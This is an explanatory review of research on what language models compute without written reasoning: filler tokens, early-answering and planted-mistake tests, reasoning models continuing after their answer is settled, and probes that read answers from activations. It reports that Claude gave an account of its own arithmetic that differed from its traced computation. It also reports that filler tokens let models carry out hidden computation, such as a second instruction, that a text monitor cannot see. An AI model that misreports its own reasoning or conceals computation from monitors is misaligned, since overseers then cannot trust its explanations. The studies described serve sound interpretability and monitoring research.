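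Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths through the network. One estimates the size of the sum, while the other works out the last digit exactly from 6 + 9. If the first path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only one of them, 95, ends in 5. The two paths can run side by side, so the model doesn't have to finish the units column before it starts on the tens, as it would with the method taught at school.

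When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the usual method of carrying the 1. So a model's account of how it reached a direct answer isn't good evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training, so even their developers have to investigate them this way. These traces show what one model did on selected prompts, not how often models use the same methods.

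### Filler tokens without any gain

If a chain of thought helps partly by giving a model more computation, meaningless text of the same length might help too. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by replacing chains with strings of dots, ranging in length from zero to the longest of 100 chains sampled for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of their eight multiple-choice tasks, and it fell slightly on two.

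Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use dots if the task and the training suit them. Their main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of items and asks whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. Take these four two-digit items:

A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13

B, C and D work, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10, which ends in 0. One way to find them is to add every pair, then look for a third item that makes both totals end in 0. There are six pairs, and none of their sums depends on another, so six dots could each add one pair at the same time. The next layer could then look for the third item.

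A small four-layer model learned to solve 3SUM perfectly with filler dots. Without them, it did much worse on longer lists, even after five times as much training. On a second task, which required decoding items and then matching pairs, the model reached 94% accuracy with filler dots.

The training had to include written chains that listed the pair sums, so that the model could learn a parallel method. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't teach it to use the dots. Most human reasoning is written as dependent steps, which might be why the models of 2023 hadn't learned to use dots from ordinary text.

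### Filler tokens in frontier models

Greenblatt reported in 2025 that newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 benefited from filler without special training. Baherwani and colleagues then tested 17 kinds of filler, including dots, animal names and the digits of pi. They use three criteria for what they call invisible reasoning: filler improves accuracy, the improvement depends on which tokens make up the filler, and different models do better with different tokens.

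The comparison between models used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, about 200 tokens in total. Each cell shows accuracy without filler, accuracy with filler, and the gain in percentage points.

| Model | Expressions | Four-digit products |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% (+11.2) | 71.8% → 81.8% (+10.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% (+10.7) | 96.0% → 97.0% (+1.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% (+8.7) | 61.0% → 65.8% (+4.8) |
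| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% (−1.8) | 70.6% → 77.9% (+7.3) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% (−1.3) | 69.6% → 69.2% (−0.4) |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% (+1.5) | 42.2% → 39.2% (−3.0) |

The paper describes its margins of error as 95% confidence intervals, but they are about 1.6 points for 1,000 questions, which is the size of one standard error. Changes of two or three points could therefore be due to chance, though the gains of around 10 points are too large for that.

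Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on the expressions is unreliable. When the researchers asked it to write the filler itself, it also wrote some reasoning in about 90% of its replies. They discarded those replies, which left mostly easier problems. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent the reasoning by writing the start of the answer for the model. Its accuracy then fell from 67% to about 57%, so discarding replies had added about 10 points. The largest gain the paper claims is 13 points.

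The second and third criteria are weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than the first. If a model does better with animal names than with Fibonacci numbers, the names might be changing how it approaches the task as well as giving it room for extra computation. Filler can have side effects. With ten examples in the prompt, animal names lowered Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on products from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers.

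Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler sometimes helped Qwen3-235B even when they blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. The model can't have used those positions to work on the problem, so some of the benefit must come from something else, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention.

### What happens at the filler positions?

Brauer and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models use filler to work on the question. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the chained equations rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. On sums that combine one remembered fact with a number from the prompt, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Accuracy on sums of two remembered facts rose by only 3 points.

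The filler had to come after the question to help. This makes sense because a token can't attend to later ones, so a dot before the question can't draw any information from it. Dots, counting and the alphabet in order gave similar gains, while scrambled sequences helped less.

When a question asked for the sum of two facts, the researchers could read the first number from the activations at early filler positions and the second at later ones. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still in the activations but their sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

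To check that the model was using this information, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the stored activations at the filler positions from the first question into the second. Before this change, the first question's answer ranked about 96th among the model's candidates for the next token on the second question. Afterwards it ranked about 11th, and the model gave it as the answer in 13% of cases. The copied activations affected the model's answer but usually didn't replace it.

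The same swap also worked on the chained equations, where the model had calculated the transferred value instead of recalling it. The other question's answer rose in rank from about 236th to 15th, but the model gave that answer only 6% of the time.

### More parallel work, but no more depth

DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers. Adding 100 dots to the prompt gives the model 100 more positions where it can work in parallel, but information still passes through the same 60 layers. The activations at a dot can hold an intermediate result, and later positions can read it, but only in higher layers than the one that produced it.

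This remains true if the model writes the dots itself. Each dot then comes from a separate pass, but it is the same token whatever that pass worked out, so the next pass doesn't get the result at its first layer. It would if the model had written "81". Pfau and colleagues explain that transformers therefore stay within TC0, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, even when the number of filler tokens grows polynomially with the length of the question. Filler can still make problems within that class, such as 3SUM, easier by giving the model a place to check each combination.

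Each step in the chained equations depends on the last, but four steps can fit within 60 layers, and DeepSeek V3 could already solve some of these problems without filler. With dots, the same intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers, but spread over more positions. The gain seems to arise because the dots help the model more reliably complete calculations that already fit within its layers. The extra positions wouldn't let it carry out a series of steps that keeps growing with the question.

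### Doing two things at once

Filler can also help a model follow a second instruction without writing about it. Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two four-digit numbers but write "N/A" instead of the answer if the product was odd. It wrote "N/A" for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on even products didn't fall. Filler made no significant difference on two harder rules, which depended on remainders after dividing by 3 or 7.

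A model can tell whether a product is odd without working it out. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so their last digits are enough. Qwen3-235B seems to have used a shortcut of this kind. With filler, it correctly identified 98.8% of the odd products, up from none, but it became much worse at the multiplication itself.

Training didn't strengthen this hidden computation much. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-235B for correct answers after filler, and the model began to use certain words clearly more often. But it gained no lasting advantage from using filler compared with answering directly.

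### Recall, pattern matching and computation

A model can answer correctly without reasoning in the pass. It may have memorised the answer, as it probably has for 12 × 12. It may also rely on an association that happens to give the right answer. For example, it might guess that the Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year were held in the United States because she is American. A model that computes the answer instead derives an intermediate result from the question and uses it to get the answer.

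The simplest way to rule out recall is to ask new questions. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model is unlikely to have seen more than a small share of their products in training. For multi-hop questions, researchers can use invented facts. To rule out a misleading association as well, they can change the intermediate result inside the model and see whether the answer changes with it, as in the swaps between chained equations.

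These explanations can also overlap within one answer. In 36 + 59, the model may remember that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but it still has to combine that digit with an estimate of the total. Recall and estimation are not enough for a product like 4,827 × 3,619 = 17,468,913. An estimate gives the first digits and 7 × 9 gives the last one, but the middle digits depend on many smaller products and carries. A model that gets most four-digit products exactly right must therefore be doing a substantial calculation internally.

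## What happens to the answer when the chain is cut short?

On many multiple-choice questions, a model gives the same answer whether it has its whole chain of thought, part of it or none. On maths problems it usually needs much of the chain, although it often goes on writing long after it has found the answer. Only an answer that stays the same with no chain shows what a model can do in something close to a single pass, though researchers tend to report both findings together as evidence that models settle on an answer early.

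### Keeping part of the chain

Early answering tests the cases between answering directly and answering after a full chain. The model first writes its whole chain and an answer. The researcher then cuts the chain after its first sentence and asks the model to answer from what is left, then repeats this with the cut after the second sentence, the third, and so on.

Lanham and colleagues print a chain of four sentences for the television question. The first two restate the percentages, the third calculates 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%, and the fourth gives the answer as D. Here are two invented sets of early answers for that chain:

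| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that can answer at once | D | D | D | D | D |
| A model that needs the calculation | B | B | B | D | D |

For the model that can answer at once, the entire chain is post-hoc reasoning, written after the conclusion was settled. The other model needs the third sentence to reach D, so only the fourth is redundant.

### The first large test

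In 2023, Lanham and colleagues became the first to use this method on a large scale, testing a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards, and 89% had three to six.

To summarise the results, they plotted how often the early answer matched the final one against the share of the chain the model had been given. The area over that curve (AOC) is 0 if the early answer always matches, and it grows as more answers change or change later in the chain.

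Suppose that a model's four-sentence chains give the final answer 40% of the time with no sentences kept, then 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% as each sentence is added. Joining these points with straight lines makes four strips, each a quarter of the chain wide. Their average heights are 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, so

area under the curve = 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.55 + 0.70 + 0.90) = 0.65

AOC = 1 − 0.65 = 0.35

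Lanham and colleagues calculated the AOC separately for each chain length, then averaged the results, weighting each by how common that length was. If 60% of the chains in this example had four sentences and an AOC of 0.35, and the other 40% had five sentences and an AOC of 0.45, the overall AOC would be 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.39.

These are their results. The column for planted mistakes comes from a second test, described below.

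| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, planted mistakes | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with a chain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic, from a civil-service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% | 4.4 |
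| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% | 0.8 |

On AQuA, the early answers seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences of the chain, where the calculation probably finished. On OpenBookQA and both ARC sets, the chain changed fewer than 10% of the answers.

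LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, but its chains raised accuracy by only one point. Averaged over all the cuts, its early answers differed from the final ones 26% of the time. They always match once the chain is complete, so the difference must have been larger nearer the start, which means the chains changed more than a quarter of the answers. HellaSwag's chains also changed more answers than those of several tasks that gained accuracy, but they made accuracy worse.

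Lanham and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought can guide the answer even when it doesn't improve accuracy. That's fair, although some of the changes in answers on LogiQA may only show that the model was unsure.

AOC follows direct accuracy much more closely than it follows the gain from the chain. As direct accuracy rises from task to task, AOC falls, with only TruthfulQA out of order. This makes sense, because a chain has little left to change when a model already gets 96% of the questions right without it.

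### Planting a mistake

A model might give the same answer with a shortened chain because it can fill in the missing steps. To check whether models use the text they do have, Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence with an incorrect version, as they did in the television chain, then let the model continue from there and asked for the answer.

The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as before, with AQuA and LogiQA well ahead of the rest. AOC was higher on all eight, probably because an error pushes the model towards a different answer, while a shortened chain only withholds information. The model also wrote new text after the error, and random variation in that text would change some answers by itself. However, a different model wrote the errors, and Lanham and colleagues could only confirm that at least 80% of its sentences contained a plausible mistake. Any sentences without one would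 make the tested model look less dependent on its chain than it was.

### Larger models and longer sums

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes. To save computation, they measured only how often a model's answer with no chain differed from its answer with a full chain. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six of them, it did so more often than any other size they tested.

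Models smaller than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from a chain, probably because they were too weak to use one well. The largest model could already answer many of the questions directly. A chain therefore seems to matter most for a model that can follow the steps but still needs them. For a given task, the model size at which this happens shifts as models improve.

The same pattern appeared in addition problems, where the model had to write the sum instead of choosing a letter. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. Models of every size were more likely to give the same answer with and without a chain when there were fewer numbers to add. For a given number of terms, larger models' two answers matched more often.

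One of the printed chains adds eight numbers in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, then adds those to get 492. The four pairs don't depend on one another, so a single pass could in principle add them all at once. The chain still made a difference on longer sums, which fits evidence that more recent models often fail to do in one pass what their layers would allow.

### Forcing a reasoning model to answer

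Four-sentence chains leave little room for redundant text. But reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so they can reach an answer early and still have most of the chain left to write.

Models with a thinking block are also harder to interrupt. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that if you close the block very early, some models continue reasoning in the visible answer. Researchers therefore write the beginning of the answer for them. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) points out that the model still gets a few forward passes before it has to answer, so it can combine information from the partial chain.

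Forcing the answer can also make a complete chain look unfinished. *OS-Pruner* describes a polynomial multiplication problem in which the model recalled the method in its thinking block, then worked out the product in the visible answer. If forced to answer as soon as the thinking ended, the model might have failed even with its whole chain.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of the thinking block. They call the resulting list of answers an answer trajectory. Here is an invented one for a multiple-choice question:

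| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D |
| Smoothed answer | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

The last answer switch comes between the fourth and fifth sentences, because every forced answer after that is D. Datta and colleagues count the tokens in the sixth and seventh sentences as written after the switch. In symbols, if *A*ᵢ is the forced answer after *i* of the *n* sentences, the last switch is at

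*t*\* = the largest *i* for which *A*ᵢ ≠ *A*ᵢ₊₁

and *t*\* = −1 if the answer never changes.

The brief flip to B after the second sentence probably means little. Datta and colleagues smooth the trajectory to remove such flips, accepting a new answer only when the model has given it several consecutive times. The last row of the table shows the result when two consecutive times are required.

But smoothing can also remove a change that matters. If the model had switched to D only after the seventh and last sentence, the smoothed row would show C throughout, and the chain would wrongly count as one that never changed the answer. The raw figures are therefore safer for judging how often a model needs its chain, although flips make the last switch look later than it should.

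### Answers that never change

Datta and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which they ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, with each question cut to four options. The numeric questions were maths problems with single-token answers. The other two tasks were writing a query for a search engine and choosing one software tool from a list. Each cell gives the range of raw results over the six set-ups.

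| Task | Chains whose answer never changed | Average number of changes | Tokens after the last switch | Share of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 2.2–4.3 | 284–663 | 35–47% |
| Numeric answer | 8–31% | 6.8–13.8 | 307–1,280 | 25–51% |
| Search query | 54–88% | 0.2–0.9 | 9–148 | 16–65% |
| Tool choice | 87–99% | 0.0–0.8 | 37–647 | 24–53% |

A model almost always picks the same tool with or without its reasoning, and on at least half of the multiple-choice questions it never changes its first answer. In maths, however, even the most consistent model changed its answer at some point on more than two-thirds of the numeric problems.

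Some of the unchanged answers match by chance, since a blind guess among four options agrees with the eventual answer about a quarter of the time. If the model keeps a matching guess until it works out the answer properly, the chain looks redundant. Search queries have a different problem. Two queries count as the same answer if a separate model rates them as similar enough, so the results for that task depend on where Datta and colleagues set the threshold.

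A simpler check in their early-stopping experiments was to remove all or nearly all of the reasoning. This lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 15 points on multiple choice and 60 on numeric problems, and Qwen3-8B's by about 24 and 60. Even where at least half of the answers never change, the chain still improves accuracy a fair amount, and the models can do very little maths without it. Sprague and colleagues found the same split between maths and other questions when they compared direct answers with full chains.

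The paper's headline figure is that Qwen3-4B's answer changes on only 32% of questions. This appears to be the smoothed rate for all four tasks together, and it is low partly because the answer hardly ever changes on tool choices. With the raw figures it would be about 37%, and without the tool choices about 51%.

The shares in the last column must leave out chains whose answer never changed. By the definition above, such a chain falls entirely after the answer is settled, so including these chains would put tool choice close to 100%. If you add them back for Qwen3-4B and count every chain equally, on average about 73% of a multiple-choice chain and 54% of a numeric one come after the answer is settled. But these averages combine chains the model didn't need with chains in which it found the answer partway through.

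### Answers found partway through

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, use a GSM8K problem to show how a model keeps writing after it finds its answer. In the problem, Carlos spends $90 to plant a lemon tree. Each year the tree will give him seven lemons that sell for $1.50 each, and it will cost $3 to look after. How many years will it take before he starts earning money?

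The model works out a yearly profit of $7.50 and divides 90 by that to get 12. It then rechecks and confirms its calculations before answering 12, using 439 tokens in total. A method that stopped the model when it reached 12 used only 238 tokens. The calculation was necessary, but the check neither changed the answer nor caught that it was wrong. After 12 years Carlos has only broken even, and he starts earning money in the thirteenth.

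Liu and Wang cut a model's chain short at different points, made the model answer, and measured how far through the chain its answer stopped changing. If the answer settles at the seventh of ten sentences, the ratio is 0.7. They tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On NaturalQuestions, factual questions that people typed into a search engine, the most common ratio was close to 0, so the model usually didn't need the chain to reach its final answer. The most common ratio was around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and around 0.9 on the 2024 AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

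In their summary, Liu and Wang say that models typically settle on an answer to maths problems after 60% of the steps. This is earlier than the peaks at 80%, but the two figures are compatible if models settle much sooner in many other chains. Larger models generally settled earlier, which is consistent with what Lanham and colleagues saw when they compared answers with and without a chain.

Other studies keep a fixed share of the chain and measure how many answers are right. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 2,391 tokens to solve MATH-500 problems. Given only the first 75% of each chain, the model still solved more than 90% of the problems it had originally solved. With the first half of the chain, it solved about three-quarters of them, and with the first quarter, nearly half.

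Han and colleagues conclude that models gather most of what they need early in the chain. This is true for many problems, but the model lost about a quarter of its correct answers when the chain was cut at the halfway point.

Shortening the chain also turned some wrong answers into right ones, which can happen when a model produces the right answer and then rejects it. In an example Liu and Wang give from NaturalQuestions, the model is asked which actress voiced Nala in *The Lion King*. It first produces the correct answer, Moira Kelly, then rejects it as not sounding right and ends up with Julie Kavner.

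You can also look for the answer in the text itself, without interrupting the model. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) records the step where the correct answer first appears in the chain. For every model tested, more than half of the chains continued for many steps after that. Qwen3-8B did no better on this measure than a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model, so better reasoning doesn't seem to make a model better at stopping.

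### A newer model with longer chains

Some of the most recent figures come from *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026), which tested Qwen3.5-9B on 1,276 hard problems, mostly maths and science, and on a broader set of 2,275 that also included logic and code. Lorup made the model answer every 2,048 tokens and looked for the point after which every forced answer agreed with the final one. The tokens after that point made up 54% of the thinking on the hard problems and 64% on the broader set. In half of all the chains, the answer was fixed within the first 36% of the thinking.

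This looks much earlier than the peaks of 0.8 and 0.9 in Liu and Wang's results. The models and problems are different, but the spacing of the forced answers probably matters too. Liu and Wang forced an answer after every sentence, so a single odd answer near the end was enough to raise the ratio to 0.9. Such answers are common, since Datta and colleagues found between one and six brief flips in the average multiple-choice or numeric chain. Forcing an answer every 2,048 tokens produces only about eight answers in a 17,000-token chain, and most flips would fall between them.

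The wide spacing also makes it harder to tell what the model can do in a single pass. The first forced answer comes after 2,048 tokens of thinking, which is several times as long as a whole chain from an ordinary chat model. If the answer is already fixed by then, the model may have computed it in a single pass or worked it out over those 2,048 tokens. The difference doesn't matter for Lorup's purpose, which was to find out how much thinking a model could skip.

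### Answers that take most of the chain

Datta and colleagues repeated their test on three harder benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Answer never changed | Share of tokens after the last switch, raw | Share of tokens after the last switch, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 49.9% | 67.1% |
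| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 16.4% | 32.9% |

According to the paper's text, between 32% and 67% of the tokens come after the last switch, but those figures are smoothed. The raw figures range from 16% to 50%.

An answer can also settle early because the model cannot improve on it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answer never changed for 39% of the questions, but the model got only 5% of all the questions right, so at least 34% had a wrong answer that never changed. Early answering measures whether the chain changes the answer, so it can give the same result for a question that is far too hard as for one that is very easy.

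The AIME row has the highest accuracy and by far the smallest share of tokens after the last switch. The row may be based on very few problems, because 72.7% and 27.2% correspond to 8 and 3 out of 11. It is also surprising that 27% of answers never changed, since He and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B solved none of the 2024 problems with an empty chain.

He and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME with only part of its chain of thought. For each length, they checked how often the correct answer already appeared somewhere in the part they kept.

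| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

With the full chain, the model got about 82% right. Half the chain therefore preserved only about 40% of that accuracy, compared with roughly three-quarters on the easier MATH-500 problems that Han and colleagues used.

At every length, accuracy is slightly below the share of chains that already contain the answer. The natural explanation is that Qwen3-32B gets a problem right when it can copy the answer from the chain, and hardly ever completes the remaining steps without writing them out. But these are totals, so they don't prove that the problems it got right were the ones whose chains contained the answer. AIME answers are also whole numbers below 1,000, and a small one could appear in a calculation by coincidence.

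*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes another case in which the answer builds up gradually. Given only the question, the model was right 1.5% of the time. Of the answers it eventually got right, fewer than 5% were already correct after the first step of the chain. On problems like these, the final answer was not available before the model started writing.

### Stopping at the right moment

If so much text comes after the answer is settled, it should be possible to stop the model sooner. The difficulty is that you only know an answer is final once you have seen the rest of the chain. Liu and Wang tried stopping as soon as the model had given the same forced answer after ten sentences in a row. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

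| Benchmark | Accuracy with the full chain | Accuracy when stopped | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 77% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% |

The rule works well for factual questions, where the model usually has its answer from the beginning. On harder problems, it often stops the model at an answer that would have changed later. Ten sentences is a small part of a long chain, and a model still setting up its equations may give the same poor guess for all ten.

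Lorup waited for three matching answers at much longer intervals of 2,048 tokens before stopping each chain, and Qwen3.5-9B still lost 2.4 to 9.2 points of accuracy. Stopping each chain at the right place would have kept every answer and used only 35% to 44% of the tokens, but that requires knowing the final answer in advance.

Training the model on its own shortest correct chains worked better. The retrained model used about a third fewer tokens on 8,983 problems, and its accuracy stayed within a point of the original. Of the thinking tokens it saved, 86% came from the part of the chain after the answer was fixed. But when Lorup let both models think for up to 80,000 tokens, the retrained one solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems, 15 of them in competition maths.

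## Can the answer be read inside the model before it is written?

You can often read a model's final answer from its activations before it writes any reasoning if the question is easy, but usually not if it is harder, although this depends on the model and the method. One way to do this is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Unlike early answering, which interrupts the model and makes it respond, a probe uses only what the model has already computed, without interrupting its reasoning.

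### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers run the model on hundreds or thousands of questions and save its activations at a chosen layer and position. They label each question with the answer the model eventually gave, whether or not it was correct. The probe learns to predict these labels from the activations, and the researchers then test it on new questions.

The simplest kind of probe compares averages. Suppose activations contained two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (3, 2) before a "yes" and (1, 2) before a "no". The difference, (2, 0), is the direction that separates the two answers. The probe scores a new question by the cosine of the angle between its activations and this direction. Activations of (4, 3) score 0.8 and activations of (3, 4) score 0.6, so "yes" is more likely for the first question.

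For yes-or-no questions, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered "yes" has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it answered "no", so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A high probe score shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. Suppose the question is whether a sentence about someone talking into an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. The activations will represent the iPhone because the model has read the word. If most anachronisms in the probe's training questions involve modern gadgets, the probe could predict "yes" from the iPhone alone, even if the model hasn't compared any dates yet.

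### Three ways to read an unfinished chain

Researchers at Goodfire AI and Harvard used probes to study what they call performative reasoning, in which a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it weren't. They don't mean that the model is being deceptive. For *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026), they tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two benchmarks with four options per question. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning. They tried to predict each model's own final answer from an unfinished chain in three ways:

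1. An attention probe reads the activations of all the tokens so far, gives more weight to the useful ones, and predicts an option from the weighted result.
2. Early answering makes the model choose a letter.
3. A monitor (here, Gemini 2.5 Flash) sees only the question and the text so far. Its instructions were not to solve the question, and to make no prediction unless the text clearly favoured an option.

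On MMLU-Redux, the probe and early answering were quite accurate from the start of the chain, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 88% accuracy across all positions. On 215 of 522 questions, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

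The researchers summarise this with a performativity rate. They divide the chain into twentieths, measure how steeply each method's accuracy is rising in each part, and average the differences between the probe's slope and the monitor's:

performativity rate = average of |probe slope − monitor slope|

For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over the chain and the monitor's from 10% to 95%, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.85, so the rate is 0.70. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the rate is 0. The same calculation works with early answering in place of the probe.

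| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Early answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's rate differs greatly between the benchmarks, but GPT-OSS's rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU-Redux. The rate is also an odd measure, because it compares how fast the two accuracies rise and ignores the gap between them. If the probe stayed at 95% and the monitor at 10% until the end, the rate would be 0, even though the text never revealed the answer.

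The monitor was told to be cautious, which also explains some of the early gap. A chain that starts by going through the options one by one doesn't favour any of them, so the monitor should make no prediction. The gap therefore shows that the model hasn't yet written down its preference, but this doesn't mean the rest of the chain has no effect.

### Model size and changes of mind

Larger models' answers were readable earlier. On MMLU-Redux, the best probes for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs averaged 55% at 1.5 billion parameters, 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. This matches what Lanham and colleagues found by removing the chain. The smaller models started out as Qwen models, though, so they differ from R1 in more than size.

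The researchers also looked at backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations, which they call inflection points. DeepSeek-R1 had 20 per 1,000 steps in chains where the probe was confident throughout, and 45 per 1,000 in the others. The figures for GPT-OSS were 53 and 96. Inflection points were therefore about twice as common when the probe was not confident throughout, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Their timing also didn't consistently match the shifts. Reconsiderations tended to follow a shift for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond.

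On one question about Python, a written realisation does match a change inside the model. As DeepSeek-R1 went through the options, the probe's confidence in option B rose to about 90%. The model then wrote that the question was about Python 3, where the syntax is different, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. So the answer can still change after the probe reaches about 90% confidence.

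On average, high confidence is still reliable enough for stopping early. *Reasoning Theater* reports that taking the probe's prediction as the answer once it reached 95% confidence cut DeepSeek-R1's token use on MMLU-Redux by 68% and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it cut token use by 33% with no loss of accuracy. GPT-OSS used 61% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 95% of its accuracy, and used 26% fewer on GPQA-Diamond and kept 98%. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, and the 80% presumably comes from a lower threshold.

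Later work found that the model matters more than the difficulty of the question. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three reasoning models to answer after every sentence and looked for the sentence that raised their confidence most. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13–23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. But they left out questions that the model could answer correctly without a chain. Many of the performative chains on MMLU-Redux probably come from such questions, so the two results are compatible.

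In one study, probes predicted whether an answer was temporary or final rather than which option it was, and stopping when the probe detected a final answer shortened the chain by up to 55%. The internal and written answers can also diverge during the chain. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that the two arrived together on only 61.9% of steps on average across nine models and seven benchmarks.

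### A decision or the next word?

A probe placed in the middle of a chain may be picking up the word the model is about to write rather than the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial puzzles with several possible answers. They examined Qwen3.5-4B's activations at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. From these activations, one probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, while another identified the final answer only 22% of the time, when chance was 19%.

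This doesn't explain away the results on MMLU. Han, Kim and Jeon ran a similar test on MMLU questions using Qwen3-8B with thinking on, and the probe for the final answer did much better than the probe for the next option mentioned. It beat its baseline by 40 points even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it wasn't just detecting which option was correct. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and an attempt to find out which of these differences mattered failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

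An answer that can be read inside the model may also differ from the one the model would give if asked. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares probes with early answering, where the model has to answer before finishing its chain, on calculations that involve carrying digits. Probes could read the carries about equally well in two versions of a model. But the model's early answers changed a lot during the chain and usually became reliably correct only near the end.

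### Reading the answer before the first word

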